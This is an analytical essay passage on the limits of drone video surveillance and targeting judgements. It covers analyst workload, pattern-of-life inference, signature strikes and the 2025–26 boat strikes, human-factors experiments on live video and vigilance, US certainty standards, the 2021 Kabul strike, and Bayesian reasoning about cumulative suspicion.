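A wide-area camera may record everything in the open, but analysts see only the footage they have time for. Dave Bullock of Sierra Nevada told Aviation Today that with a wide-area system "you're not going to miss things". John Marion, who worked on the earliest versions, was more realistic in the same article: "You're not collecting it because anyone's going to look at all of it."

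Ordinary drones were already recording more video than people could watch. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, cites a 2010 article which reported that US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan produced 24 years' worth of video in 2009 and were expected to produce thirty times as much in 2011. Watching the 2009 video once, about 210,000 hours, would occupy 105 people for a year if each watched for 2,000 hours. The amount expected in 2011 would occupy more than 3,000.

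Live watching takes more people, because somebody has to be there at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Having one person watch each of ARGUS-IS's 65 windows round the clock would take 273 people, not counting cover for illness and leave, and together they would see that 1 per cent of the picture. Actual staffing is heavier. The Guardian counts a video crew of thirty for one ordinary drone patrol. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Multi-Aperture Sparse Imager Video System* acknowledges that the volume and complexity of wide-area imagery can keep analysts from producing useful assessments in time.

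Analysts who are short of time watch the footage related to a suspicion. The same archive might show that a suspicious car at the roadside belongs to a man who stops there every week to repair a water pipe, but someone has to look for that evidence, and a team hunting a bomber has less reason to do so.

The shortage persists in 2026. An Air Force general told senators that the service still flies 56 Reaper combat lines worldwide, according to *Cramer Emphasizes Importance of ISR, Counter-UAS Capabilities*, from Senator Cramer's office. If each line keeps one camera running round the clock, the fleet records 56 years of video every year, more than twice the total for 2009. Armed forces increasingly use software to search this video. The general was worried about Reaper losses and wanted to replace as many of the lost aircraft as possible. Older surveillance aircraft are leaving service without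 a clear replacement. Long watches depend on slow aircraft that can circle without being shot down, so such watches may be hardest to carry out in the wars where commanders have the least information.

### How a pattern of life is built

Watching one place for days takes less equipment than watching a whole area, but more patience. Analysts watching a compound record the time and vehicle for each arrival and departure, and how many adults and children they think they see. After some days they look for routines. Children might leave at seven and a white pickup at eight, and the same two men might sit under the same tree most evenings. Intercepted calls or an informant may supply names. The resulting pattern of life helps with several decisions that a short look cannot support.

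Prolonged watching can help a commander judge whether a building is empty. The number of people inside equals the number there at the start, plus those who have gone in, minus those who have come out. Video shows people entering and leaving, but a team that starts watching at noon does not know how many were already inside. After a night and a morning, most residents will have shown themselves, though a bedridden one will not appear however long the team watches. If someone enters while the camera is following a car, the count will be too low while that person is inside.

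A pattern of life is most useful for choosing when to strike. If a man drives alone along an open road most mornings, the commander can strike him there instead of at his house. The commander doesn't need to know why he makes the trip, and the crew can check on the day that he is alone. The main danger is a visitor who comes too rarely to be seen during the days of watching. If relatives visit at random on one day in four, there is still about a one in eighteen chance of ten days in a row without a visit (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056), so ten such days don't show that the eleventh will be safe. The watching before the Kabul strike lasted only eight hours.

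Analysts can also notice a departure from routine. If a street is empty when children usually play there, residents may know of an ambush. There may equally be a funeral or a school holiday, and analysts can't tell which from a record of four ordinary weekdays.

### From behaviour to hostile status

None of this establishes that the man in the pickup is a fighter. Watching him for longer helps if he does something only a fighter would do, but it adds very little if he just repeats what he did on the first day. A farmer who carries a rifle against thieves will carry it on every day of a ten-day watch, and the log will then contain ten sightings of the same ambiguous fact. Contact with a known militant is similarly ambiguous, because his visitors include his brother, his landlord and the man who repairs his generator.

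The inference is even less reliable because fighters are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 men in a district are fighters, and a pattern of behaviour fits 80 per cent of the fighters but only 2 per cent of the others. The pattern then fits 80 fighters and 198 other men, so fewer than three in ten of the men it fits are fighters. These numbers are invented, but any pattern that is fairly common among civilians will have the same problem where fighters are few.

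The United States has killed many people on this kind of inference in signature strikes, where the attacker does not know who the targets are and selects them because their behaviour fits a pattern. *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* gives examples such as carrying weapons at a place that terrorists are known to visit, or communicating with known terrorists. Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, a study of the strikes' legality, finds that most American drone attacks had been signature strikes. In an abstract posted before publication, Heller (2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were leaders or organisers of middle rank or above. As many as 460 of the deaths may therefore have depended on what people appeared to be doing. Those 460 people were not necessarily civilians, since a low-ranking fighter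 is also a lawful target in an armed conflict.

Defenders reasonably argue that a target need not be named. Soldiers in ordinary wars rarely know whom they are shooting at, and the legality of targeting someone depends on what that person is or does. Firing a mortar, for example, is enough to identify men as targets. A rule requiring names would also protect any group that kept its membership secret. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer for part of the Obama administration, has defended that era's strikes by pointing to their process, which included legal memos, meetings between agencies, colleagues assigned to argue the other side, and some refusals. Opinio Juris' *Drug Boats, Drone Strikes and the Dangers of Avoiding Mirrors* (2025) argues that process is not enough, and that once lawyers have blurred a legal limit, less scrupulous governments will exploit the ambiguity. Even a careful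 process also cannot supply missing facts.

Heller asks whether each signature is adequate evidence, which is more useful than a verdict on signature strikes as a whole. In a lecture that UCLA summarised, he argued that carrying a gun is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen carry one, and that a mainly civilian compound is a target only while someone is using it for military purposes. He held that three signatures are never lawful: being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and travelling with other armed men by truck through territory that al-Qaeda controls. All of these are easy to see from the air, which is presumably part of the reason they are used.

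### The boat strikes of 2025 and 2026

The question arose again in September 2025, when the United States began killing people on boats it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counts the attack of 30 November 2026 as the 73rd the military has disclosed, and cites an Associated Press total of at least 246 dead. The military said the boat was on an established trafficking route and that "confirmed intelligence" showed its involvement. It did not identify the six people it killed.

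Officials deny that these are signature strikes. Sara Jacobs, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, recounted their explanation that the strikes are "not just about pattern of life", though officials do not know every person on board either (New York Times reporting, relayed in torre.news' *Trump's 'drug boat' attacks mirror controversial Obama-era tactic*). They rely on intelligence that links the vessel to a trafficking organisation, according to CNN reporting in the Latin Times. Such intelligence may well be better than a pattern of behaviour, but it concerns the boat, and everyone aboard then takes on the boat's status by association. Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that briefers said they did not need to positively identify individuals before striking.

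Jacobs also argued that the United States is not in an armed conflict with the cartels. If she is right, better surveillance would not make the strikes lawful, because outside war a state may not kill people merely for smuggling. WOLA, a human rights organisation that works on Latin America, objects to the officials calling the people on board "affiliates", a term that could include people a few steps removed from any criminal group. It thinks passengers, migrants, fishermen or poor couriers were very probably among the dead.

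The first boat struck, on 2 September 2025, carried eleven people. Almost every later strike killed between one and four, and a crew carrying drugs has little reason to fill its boat with passengers. A senior official concedes in The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) that some of the eleven may have been victims of human trafficking.

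## What experiments show about live video and decisions

People watching a drone feed can miss an important fact that it shows. They can also watch so intently that they overlook the same fact in a written report. The case for video assumes that both errors are uncommon. Researchers cannot run controlled trials on real strikes, so most of the evidence comes from simulated fires, foot patrols, rescues and inspections.

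### Seeing, understanding and foreseeing

Much of this research measures situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. A screener watching the farmhouse reaches the first level by noticing two men lifting long objects onto a truck. She reaches the second by working out that the objects are rockets, not irrigation pipes, and the third by foreseeing that the truck will leave within minutes and pass a school.

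Video helps most with perceiving. To understand what the men are doing, the screener needs to know things not in the picture, such as whether anyone has fired rockets from that field or whether the farmer is laying pipes this month. Predicting where the truck will go requires knowing the roads and people's habits. A sharper feed can therefore make a commander feel better informed without improving the commander's understanding.

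How much weight an experiment deserves also depends on whether it measured what people knew or how informed they felt. Some researchers stop a simulation without warning and ask factual questions about it, while others let it finish and ask people to rate their own awareness. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison in which the factual questions captured what people knew, while the self-ratings were more closely tied to how confident they felt. Self-ratings are therefore poor evidence of what an overconfident viewer knows. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) lists awareness with trust, boredom and vigilance among states that researchers understand in outline but struggle to define precisely or measure directly.

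### Eight fire commanders and a drone feed

In the experiment that bears most directly on the assumption, eight incident commanders, the officers who direct the response to a fire or accident, each managed a simulated fire at a petrochemical plant. They had a simulated live drone feed as well as the usual sources of information. During the exercise the situation changed in important ways that the video did not show but the other sources did. Nearly all the commanders missed those changes. McGuirl, Sarter and Woods (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, concluded that the commanders trusted the video too much, looked for less information elsewhere and considered fewer explanations of what was happening. The journal version, *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task*, adds that they did little cross-checking between sources.

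Several features of video probably contribute to this. Moving pictures attract the eye, a quality psychologists call salience. A feed also updates itself, whereas someone has to open a written report or telephone a colleague. Watching the screen leaves less time for reading the message log. This narrowing of attention can sustain itself, because a commander who sees nothing alarming has little reason to ask further questions and so may miss information that would have caused alarm.

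In extreme cases, a person fixes on one piece of information and misses others that are critical, which researchers call attentional tunnelling. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, cite an earlier study in which firefighters said that once they had found a victim, they wanted to give the victim all their attention. This is often right in a rescue, but during a strike the same instinct would keep everyone watching the suspect while a message about an aid convoy went unread.

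Eight people is a very small sample. If "nearly all" means seven of the eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share among such commanders runs from 47 to 99.7 per cent. All eight had the feed, so the exercise cannot show how many would have missed the changes without it. The researchers also deliberately put the decisive changes outside the picture, and the video might have seemed very helpful if they had put them inside it. The exercise is good evidence that experienced professionals can fail in this way, but it gives little indication of how often they do.

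The design does resemble some real strikes, though. In the attacks on the aid convoy and the Kunduz hospital, the facts that would have protected people were in documents, not in the video. The drone operator in Gaza never received the document, so he cannot have ignored it. The gunship crew at Kunduz was more like the fire commanders, because it never asked anyone to check the no-strike list.

Kunduz also shows that live video does not always outweigh other sources, since the crew believed the controller on the radio over its own video. The crew could see the men but could not tell who they were, and the controller gave them an answer. Viewers may rely on whoever sounds sure to tell them what they are seeing, and confirmation bias can then make later pictures seem to agree.

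### Soldiers on patrol

In *Close Target Reconnaissance* (2017), Oron-Gilad and Parmet had 22 men each walk a 2 km route through a military training town, where they encountered civilians, moving and stationary suspects, and improvised bombs. One group could see video from a ground robot 20 to 50 m ahead of them, on a small display held up to one eye. The researchers timed the stages of each decision: observing, orienting (working out what is happening and where), deciding and acting.

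The men with the video were slower to respond to threats and to orient themselves. They also reported more work and frustration, and more difficulty paying attention to their surroundings. The researchers attribute part of this to the novelty of the equipment and to how they had set it up, so practice might reduce the effect. A patrolling soldier also has to choose between watching the display and watching the street, which a Reaper crew in Nevada does not. This problem applies more to a controller near the fighting who is holding a tablet, and perhaps to a commander who has to take phone calls while watching a feed.

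Another study of infantrymen found that more video helped. In *Is more information better* (2013), Ophir-Arbelle and colleagues gave 30 former infantry soldiers either a drone's view alone or views from both a drone and a ground robot. With both views, the soldiers identified things better in two scenarios and made fewer false reports. They oriented themselves better in one scenario and no worse in the other. They also found the task less demanding, and eye-movement recordings confirmed that they used both views.

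The extra feed helped because it showed what the drone could not, such as the front of a person whom the drone filmed only from above. It may also have helped soldiers match the overhead picture to the ground, which can be hard. *Changes in perspective may affect how useful drones really are* (Shipman, 2017) describes research at North Carolina State University in which users had trouble working out from drone images where objects were on the ground. Ophir-Arbelle and colleagues compared two feeds with one, so their results do not show that soldiers do better with video than without it.

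### Rescuers who did better with video

The clearest result in favour of video comes from a University of Nottingham experiment reported by Li, Lawson and colleagues (2025) in *Human Factors in Emergency Rescue*. The researchers put 40 people without rescue training into pairs. One partner searched a virtual collapsed building for survivors while the other directed the search. Each pair did two runs by voice alone and two in which the commander could see what the searcher saw, swapping roles so that each partner commanded under both conditions. The researchers excluded one pair as an outlier and analysed the other 19.

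With video, the pairs finished sooner, walked less and reported a lower workload. Their conversations suggest this was because the searcher no longer had to describe the surroundings, which was slow and prone to error. With voice alone, the commander had to ask repeatedly what the searcher could see to work out where the searcher was. With video, the commander could compare the view with the map and give a direction.

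The gains in time and distance are believable because a computer recorded them. The effect on workload is harder to accept at face value. Its partial eta squared, the share of variation a condition explains after other effects are removed, was 0.99 out of a possible 1, which is extraordinarily high for self-ratings by people who knew whether they had video. The task also suited video well, because it involved only finding the way, and everything the commander needed was on the map or in the picture.

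Police1 describes a Canadian experiment in which researchers staged a ten-car collision with seven hazards, including a power line, a fuel spill and an active shooter. They randomly assigned 21 student paramedics either to walk round the scene or to direct a drone pilot and watch the video. According to EMS1, both groups found every hazard. The drone group took 3 minutes 41 seconds on average and the walkers 2 minutes 34 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to show that the two methods are equally fast, and because everyone found every hazard, the test was too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy. The results do suggest that remote viewers can do very well when they know what kinds of thing to look for and can direct the camera.

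Researchers at the FAA, the American aviation regulator, flew drones during live-fire training for airport fire crews. They judged from the footage and the crews' feedback that thermal and ordinary cameras significantly improved incident commanders' awareness. The exercises were more realistic than a simulation, and commanders' opinions are some evidence of the cameras' value. But commanders cannot report the failure that McGuirl and colleagues found, because those who miss a change do not know they missed it.

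### When more reports do not help

The problem may come partly from the amount of information, not only from pictures. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tested this with text reports, asking 24 of the laboratory's civilian employees to find targets on a grid map by sending out four units. For each target, participants received one, five or nine reports. Each report had an even chance of being right, and a wrong one was off by a single square. Someone who read reports placing a target at C7 and C9 could therefore be certain it was at C8.

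With one report, participants took 19.1 seconds on average to reach a target, and with five or nine they took 21.1. The difference was not significant, so the extra reports had no clear effect on speed. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly became much faster as the number of reports increased, so the additional information was useful, but participants did not manage to use it while new targets appeared every 15 seconds.

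In a second experiment, 28 pairs of students shared the job, with one acting as intelligence officer and the other as operations officer. In some pairs each partner saw only what their role needed, while in others both saw everything. Seeing everything did not make pairs significantly faster, but it lowered their ratings of their own awareness from 3.32 to 3.04 on a four-point scale and reduced their trust in their partners.

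The researchers also varied what they told students about the reliability of two sources, one of which was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Students with reversed labels took 17.0 seconds per target, against 13.2 for students with no labels and 11.2 for those with correct ones. Only the slowdown from the reversed labels was statistically clear. This suggests that a strike cell can do worse by trusting a source too much than by not knowing how reliable it is. The fire commanders made a similar mistake when they treated the video as a guide to the whole fire.

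Sharing can also help. In *The Effect of a Shared Tactical Picture on Distributed Decision Making* (2022), a University of Adelaide thesis, 14 pairs tried to identify ships. They got a median of 33 per cent right when both partners could see all the sensor data, and 27 per cent when each saw only part of it and had to ask for the rest. They also reported less effort when they could both see everything. The two results are consistent if extra information helps people who lack something they need but distracts people who already have it. Even the higher score was poor, and neither experiment involved video.

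More detail may also change how commanders spend their time. Cerar (2011), in *Examining the Impact of Increasing Location-Based Information Fidelity on Command Center Decision-Making*, gave people in a simulated command centre more detailed information about where their field teams were. Their awareness improved, and they performed better when their workload was very low or very high. But they may also have begun to micromanage. A general who can watch a drone feed may similarly be tempted to direct the camera, which takes attention away from the questions only a general can ask.

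### Several feeds at once

Strike cells and drone crews often watch more than one video feed at once. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, 18 students and research staff watched four simulated camera feeds from either a self-driving car or a drone in crowded airspace. Up to three other vehicles then rushed at the car or drone from about 50 m away, at 15 m a second. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, partly because the researchers had made its task harder. The vehicles approaching the drone could start from 14 points at three heights, compared with eight points at a single height for the car.

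In a simulator, a vest that vibrated on the side danger was coming from raised people's ratings of their own awareness without adding to their workload, even when the screens were off. Self-ratings partly reflect confidence, so this result does not show that people knew more without a picture. It suggests, however, that a viewer may gain more from knowing where to look than from another screen. The vest relied on the simulator's exact data about where the danger was, and a strike cell has no such source.

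*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used factual questions instead of self-ratings. Six professional drone pilots wore headsets that displayed a three-dimensional model of a site and supervised up to 15 simulated drones as they inspected buildings. The pilots kept track of about five to ten drones, but with more than that they mostly reacted to alerts instead of following the whole fleet. The drones flew themselves, and the pilots did not have to follow targets that move or hide, or work out whether a building was a school. Watching people is much harder, so the newer arrangement in which one operator controls up to three Reapers may be more demanding than these numbers suggest.

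Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings of simulated search missions to 26 students taking a course on drone software. Several drones reported events at the same time, and a few of the reports were wrong, including one in which a drone had mistaken a ball for a person. Most of the students (83 per cent) could not understand or check everything happening at once. Experienced operators would probably do better, but they too can look closely at only one picture at a time.

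### Hours in front of the screen

Most of these experiments are short, while a drone crew may watch one house for a whole shift. Research on long watches goes back to 1943, when Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He had people watch a radar-like display for rare signals. According to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, their detection rate fell markedly within the first half hour, and later researchers have often found the same.

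Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count this decline among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause. One theory is that the body's general level of arousal falls, in which case a more stimulating task should help. Another is that watching uses up a limited mental resource, in which case people need rest. Wang and Pinto point out that having too little to do can itself make people perform worse, so a quiet feed is not necessarily easy to watch.

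*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* lists military surveillance and drone operation among the jobs that require this kind of attention. The closest civilian comparison may be air traffic control, where people sit at screens for shifts that regularly exceed six hours. The review *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* finds that little physical activity combined with a constant need for attention reliably reduces detection, sometimes without the controller or supervisor noticing.

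A small decline in how often a screener notices movements can make a pattern-of-life log unreliable. Suppose 20 people go in or out of a house during a watch, and the screener notices each movement 98 per cent of the time. The chance of a complete log is about two in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If fatigue cuts the rate to 95 per cent, the chance falls to little more than one in three (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A missed entry may lead the commander to believe that an occupied house is empty. The numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any count that depends on seeing every movement.

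Crews can take turns, talk to each other and replay the recording, which Mackworth's volunteers could not do. A second viewer also helps, but less than if the two viewers' lapses were unrelated. In that case, two people who each miss one movement in ten would both miss only one in a hundred. But both are likely to be tired at four in the morning, and both will miss whatever the camera did not show.

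### From a simulated fire to a strike

Strike teams could do better or worse than the people in these experiments. They have more training than students, and they can divide the video, radio and intelligence reports among different people. When no soldiers are in danger, they may have hours to check what they think they have seen. But a drone crew may never learn that the man it killed was a farmer, whereas a paramedic who misses a fuel spill is likely to find out. Without such feedback, experience may make people more confident but no more accurate.

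The tasks differ too. The commanders in Li and colleagues' study needed to know where someone was, and the paramedics had to find hazards in plain view. A strike cell has some similar questions, such as whether the road is clear or whether a child has come out of the house. Live video should help a great deal with these, especially if the alternative is a spoken description or an old photograph. The experiments give much less reason to expect it to help establish whether the truck belongs to a charity, whether the building is on a protected list or whose guard is carrying the gun.

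Video does harm when it distracts people from the source that could answer such a question. This is most likely when a commander is short of time, the picture is gripping, and the contrary evidence is in a log entry or would come from a call nobody has made yet. Having one person check the other sources, away from the screen, might prevent this, though none of these experiments tested it. A second feed from a different angle can correct the first, but it can't provide information that no camera can capture.

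## How certain a judgement made from video can be

Even after reading every report and watching the whole feed, a screener still has to judge what the people on screen are doing and how sure she is. The case for video depends on screeners usually being right and knowing accurately how often they are wrong. Positive identification covers only whether the target is lawful, so a strike cell must separately judge whether the weapon will also hurt civilians. American policy requires "reasonable" or "near" certainty for each judgement.

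### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

From 2013, the Obama administration required near certainty that the lawful target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt before a strike away from active war zones. On the battlefields of Afghanistan and Iraq, the rules of engagement required only reasonable certainty about the target. Near certainty is the stricter standard, but the policies attach no percentage to either phrase.

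In 2017 the first Trump administration lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty, as Human Rights Watch (2017) reported. It still required near certainty that no civilian would die, according to Just Security, but officials often made exceptions. Middle East Eye describes one that required only reasonable certainty when the civilians at risk were adult men. This exception weakened the rule for the civilians whom analysts are most likely to mistake for fighters on a screen.

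President Biden tightened the rules in October 2022. Outside Iraq and Syria, strikes then needed the president's permission and near certainty that they would harm no civilians (Kokotakis, 2023). President Trump loosened the rules again in early 2025 and widened the range of people whom commanders may target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Defense Secretary Hegseth confirmed the change on 28 February. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025) reported that commanders no longer need Washington's permission for each strike.

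The strikes on alleged drug boats show that it matters what officials are certain about. The Reiss Center on Law and Security summarises an analysis in which the legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Rebecca Ingber discuss a "reasonable certainty" standard in that campaign. But briefers told Representative Jacobs that a connection to a listed group or an affiliate was enough. Relatives of two Trinidadians killed on 14 October 2025 are suing the United States. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), they allege that the men were on their way home after fishing and doing farm work in Venezuela. If that is true, officials could have been right about the boat's route and still wrong about the passengers.

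Just Security's questions for Congress to ask Hegseth include what level of certainty and how many forms of positive identification the boat campaign requires. Senator Tim Kaine, who read the files on roughly the first 46 strikes, saw a "profound mismatch" between the strikes and the assumptions in the classified legal opinion behind them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon’s internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the campaign followed the military's own targeting process, but not whether the strikes were legal, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026). The standard is even less clear for the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, because Hegseth has said that American forces are fighting without "stupid" rules of engagement,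 as WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026) reports.

The law of armed conflict still applies when a president changes targeting policy. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that, in the situations the near-certainty policy was written for, the law alone may require almost as much certainty, although people often describe near certainty as a voluntary standard far above what the law demands. The argument seems right for drones that are not under fire, because their crews can feasibly do a great deal of checking.

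If near certainty meant 99 per cent and reasonable certainty meant 90 per cent, both invented figures, then near certainty would allow one mistaken identification in a hundred strikes and reasonable certainty would allow ten. This comparison holds only if teams judge their own certainty accurately. The team that carried out the Kabul strike believed it had reached reasonable certainty.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

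On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. American forces expected another attack at any moment. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, described the next three days in detail in a press briefing, CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, leaders at the airport and in the strike cell received more than 60 reports of imminent threats. One recurring report was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound where the group's planners were supposed to be working, and on the morning of 29 August as many as six Reapers watched it.

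A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was 43 and worked for an American aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, so the exchange "wasn't lost on people", according to Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who later investigated the strike (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine). Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that the exchange was innocent and that Ahmadi's boss was handing over a laptop bag.

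The car picked up another man with a bag and at 9:35 reached a compound that contained the aid group's office. The strike cell did not know whose office it was. At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time, intelligence came in that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul, which must have seemed to match the scene on the screen.

The Corolla stopped at another office building and was back at the aid group's compound by two o'clock. Several men loaded the boot with containers of water, which the cell took for explosives. Ahmadi was taking the water home because the supply there was unreliable. He left at 3:47 to give three passengers a lift home from work, and dropped them off one by one.

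At 4:51 Ahmadi backed into the courtyard of his home, 3 km from the airport and the closest he had come to it all day. His cousin, a former contractor for the US military, walked up to the car, and the cell judged him to be an accomplice. The missile struck at 4:53. The team had chosen that moment because the car was standing still and they believed the area was clear of civilians, and they had set the missile to explode inside the vehicle to limit the harm. It killed three men and seven children, the youngest aged two. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict, lists three of Ahmadi's children among the dead.

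The cell also misread the explosion. It was much larger than a Hellfire missile should cause, and Central Command announced the same day that "significant secondary explosions" showed there had been explosives in the car. Investigators later decided that gas from a propane tank behind the car had most likely ignited. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was still calling the strike "righteous" on 1 September, although people inside the command already had good reason to doubt it. Central Command has released 66 partly redacted pages of its first investigation, and the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that six of the nine witnesses had heard almost at once that civilians might be dead. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children had been killed. McKenzie admitted the mistake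 on 17 September, a week after New York Times reporters identified Ahmadi.

### What the investigators concluded

Said interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), accepts that those involved believed the car was a threat. It attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and finds no violation of law.

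Said thought the intelligence about an attack was probably sound, but that the cell went wrong early in the day when it tied that intelligence to one house and car. McKenzie had defended the choice of house because militants fired rockets from it the next day, but later New York Times reporting, which Just Security cites, suggests that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was. Said did not disclose the specific intelligence behind the suspicion of Ahmadi, according to The Intercept (2021).

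Anchoring is the pull of a first estimate on later ones. The anchor here was the stop at 8:52, which made the team suspect one of the most ordinary cars in Afghanistan. Confirmation bias explains why, once the team thought it was watching a bomber, it interpreted every bag and jug to fit that belief and asked only whether a bomber might carry it.

Something similar happened on the Gaza beach in 2014. Krebs recounts from the Israeli state's court filings that a naval intelligence officer testified that children and men run differently and that he "had a feeling" the figures were adults. The only visible sign the state offered was that the figures moved "swiftly". Krebs replies that boys on a beach also run about, that trained fighters might move slowly out of caution, and that the figures were scattered. The officer probably took the running as evidence of age more because of what he expected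 than because of what the video showed.

Hindsight distorts in the other direction. In NPR's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022), Azmat Khan, one of the New York Times reporters who reconstructed the Kabul footage, describes Ahmadi as a man doing his job. But she knew who he was before she interpreted what he did. His innocence was not obvious from the air, and the summary of Said's investigation makes this point in the team's defence. Still, the team only needed to notice that almost nothing he did distinguished him from an innocent man.

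### Whether it was an honest mistake

A mistaken belief does not by itself make a strike unlawful, so Said's conclusion depends on what the cell could feasibly have found out in eight hours. His full report is classified, as is the Pentagon inspector general's separate review, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022), so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind his public conclusion.

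Just Security's main objection is that Said treated the strike as a special case by limiting his recommendations to urgent, defensive strikes in cities, although analysts can misread ordinary behaviour whenever they interpret video. The article expresses some sympathy for the operators but says it is hard to understand why the military, after twenty years in Kabul, had no usable record of where an American aid group worked. Six years earlier, a gunship crew had attacked the Kunduz hospital without consulting the no-strike list. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU told the Washington Examiner that the personnel "saw what they wanted to see and not reality".

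McKenzie and Said also disagreed about the time pressure. McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", while Said thought the short timeline had made careful analysis difficult. They can both be right, because eight hours is enough time to find out whose office a man has been in, though not to learn his routine.

Talbert and Wolfendale raise a philosophical objection in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*. They accept that people who kill civilians by accident often do not know what they are doing, but argue that ignorance excuses them only if it does not come from caring too little about the victims. A driver who runs someone over because he never looked did not intend it, but others blame him for not looking. Talbert and Wolfendale think that this excuse applies to few, if any, civilian deaths from drone strikes. They add that if responsibility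 depends on what each individual knew, no one appears responsible, because many people contribute to a strike and each knows only part of what is happening.

The cell was also worried about the thousands of civilians crowded around the airport, many of whom could have died if the car had carried a bomb and the cell had waited. This is a good defence of the people who had to choose at 4:51, but a much weaker one of an organisation that had used drones for two decades and, on Said's own findings, still needed a procedure for countering confirmation bias. Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) also criticises long-standing problems in how the military analyses intelligence. CBS News reported that the Pentagon expected to discipline nobody, because the two generals the defence secretary had asked for advice recommended nothing on accountability.

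### What three suspicious acts are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how a careful team can end up so sure and so wrong. In terms of odds it reads:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if he is an attacker ÷ chance of it if he is not)

The fraction in brackets measures how strong the evidence is. If an attacker is five times more likely than an ordinary driver to carry a certain kind of bag, seeing the bag multiplies the odds by five. If the two are equally likely to carry one, the fraction is 1, and seeing the bag should not change the odds.

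Suppose analysts see three cues: a bag, heavy containers and a stop near the airport. Each is five times more likely to appear if the driver is an attacker. If the cues are independent, so that one does not make the others more likely among attackers or among other drivers, together they multiply the odds that the driver is an attacker by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If the cues overlap, because anyone who delivers goods tends to show all three, they might multiply the odds by only 10. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of the real odds in Kabul.

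| Chance that he is an attacker, before the cues | After three independent cues (× 125) | After three overlapping cues (× 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 11% | about 1% |
| 50% | over 99% | about 91% |

The starting probability matters more than anything the analysts see afterwards. One in a thousand might be reasonable, even generous, for a white Corolla picked at random in a city full of them, and fifty per cent for one that has just stopped at a known ISIS-K compound during an attack. The fifty per cent row applies only if the cell had the right compound. If it had the wrong one, the same bag and jugs that seemed conclusive should have left it thinking that Ahmadi was very probably harmless.

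A factor of five is also high for the sight of a man with a bag. To estimate it, analysts have to ask how many innocent drivers in Kabul would do the same thing, and someone looking for a bomber may never ask. They also have to count the evidence that he was not a bomber. Ahmadi spent hours at an office and drove his colleagues home, which is normal for a commuter and unlikely for someone with a car full of explosives. If those errands together were ten times as likely for a commuter as for a bomber, they would cancel the overlapping cues, and a suspicion that began at 50 per cent would stay at 50 per cent.

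Longer watching can make mistaken suspicion more likely, because it gives an innocent person more chances to look suspicious. If an ordinary driver has a 20 per cent chance in any given hour of doing something that could pass for preparing an attack, the chance of at least one such act over eight hours is 83 per cent (1 − 0.8⁸). A team that sees one such act after watching all day has therefore learnt very little, although it will probably feel more certain.

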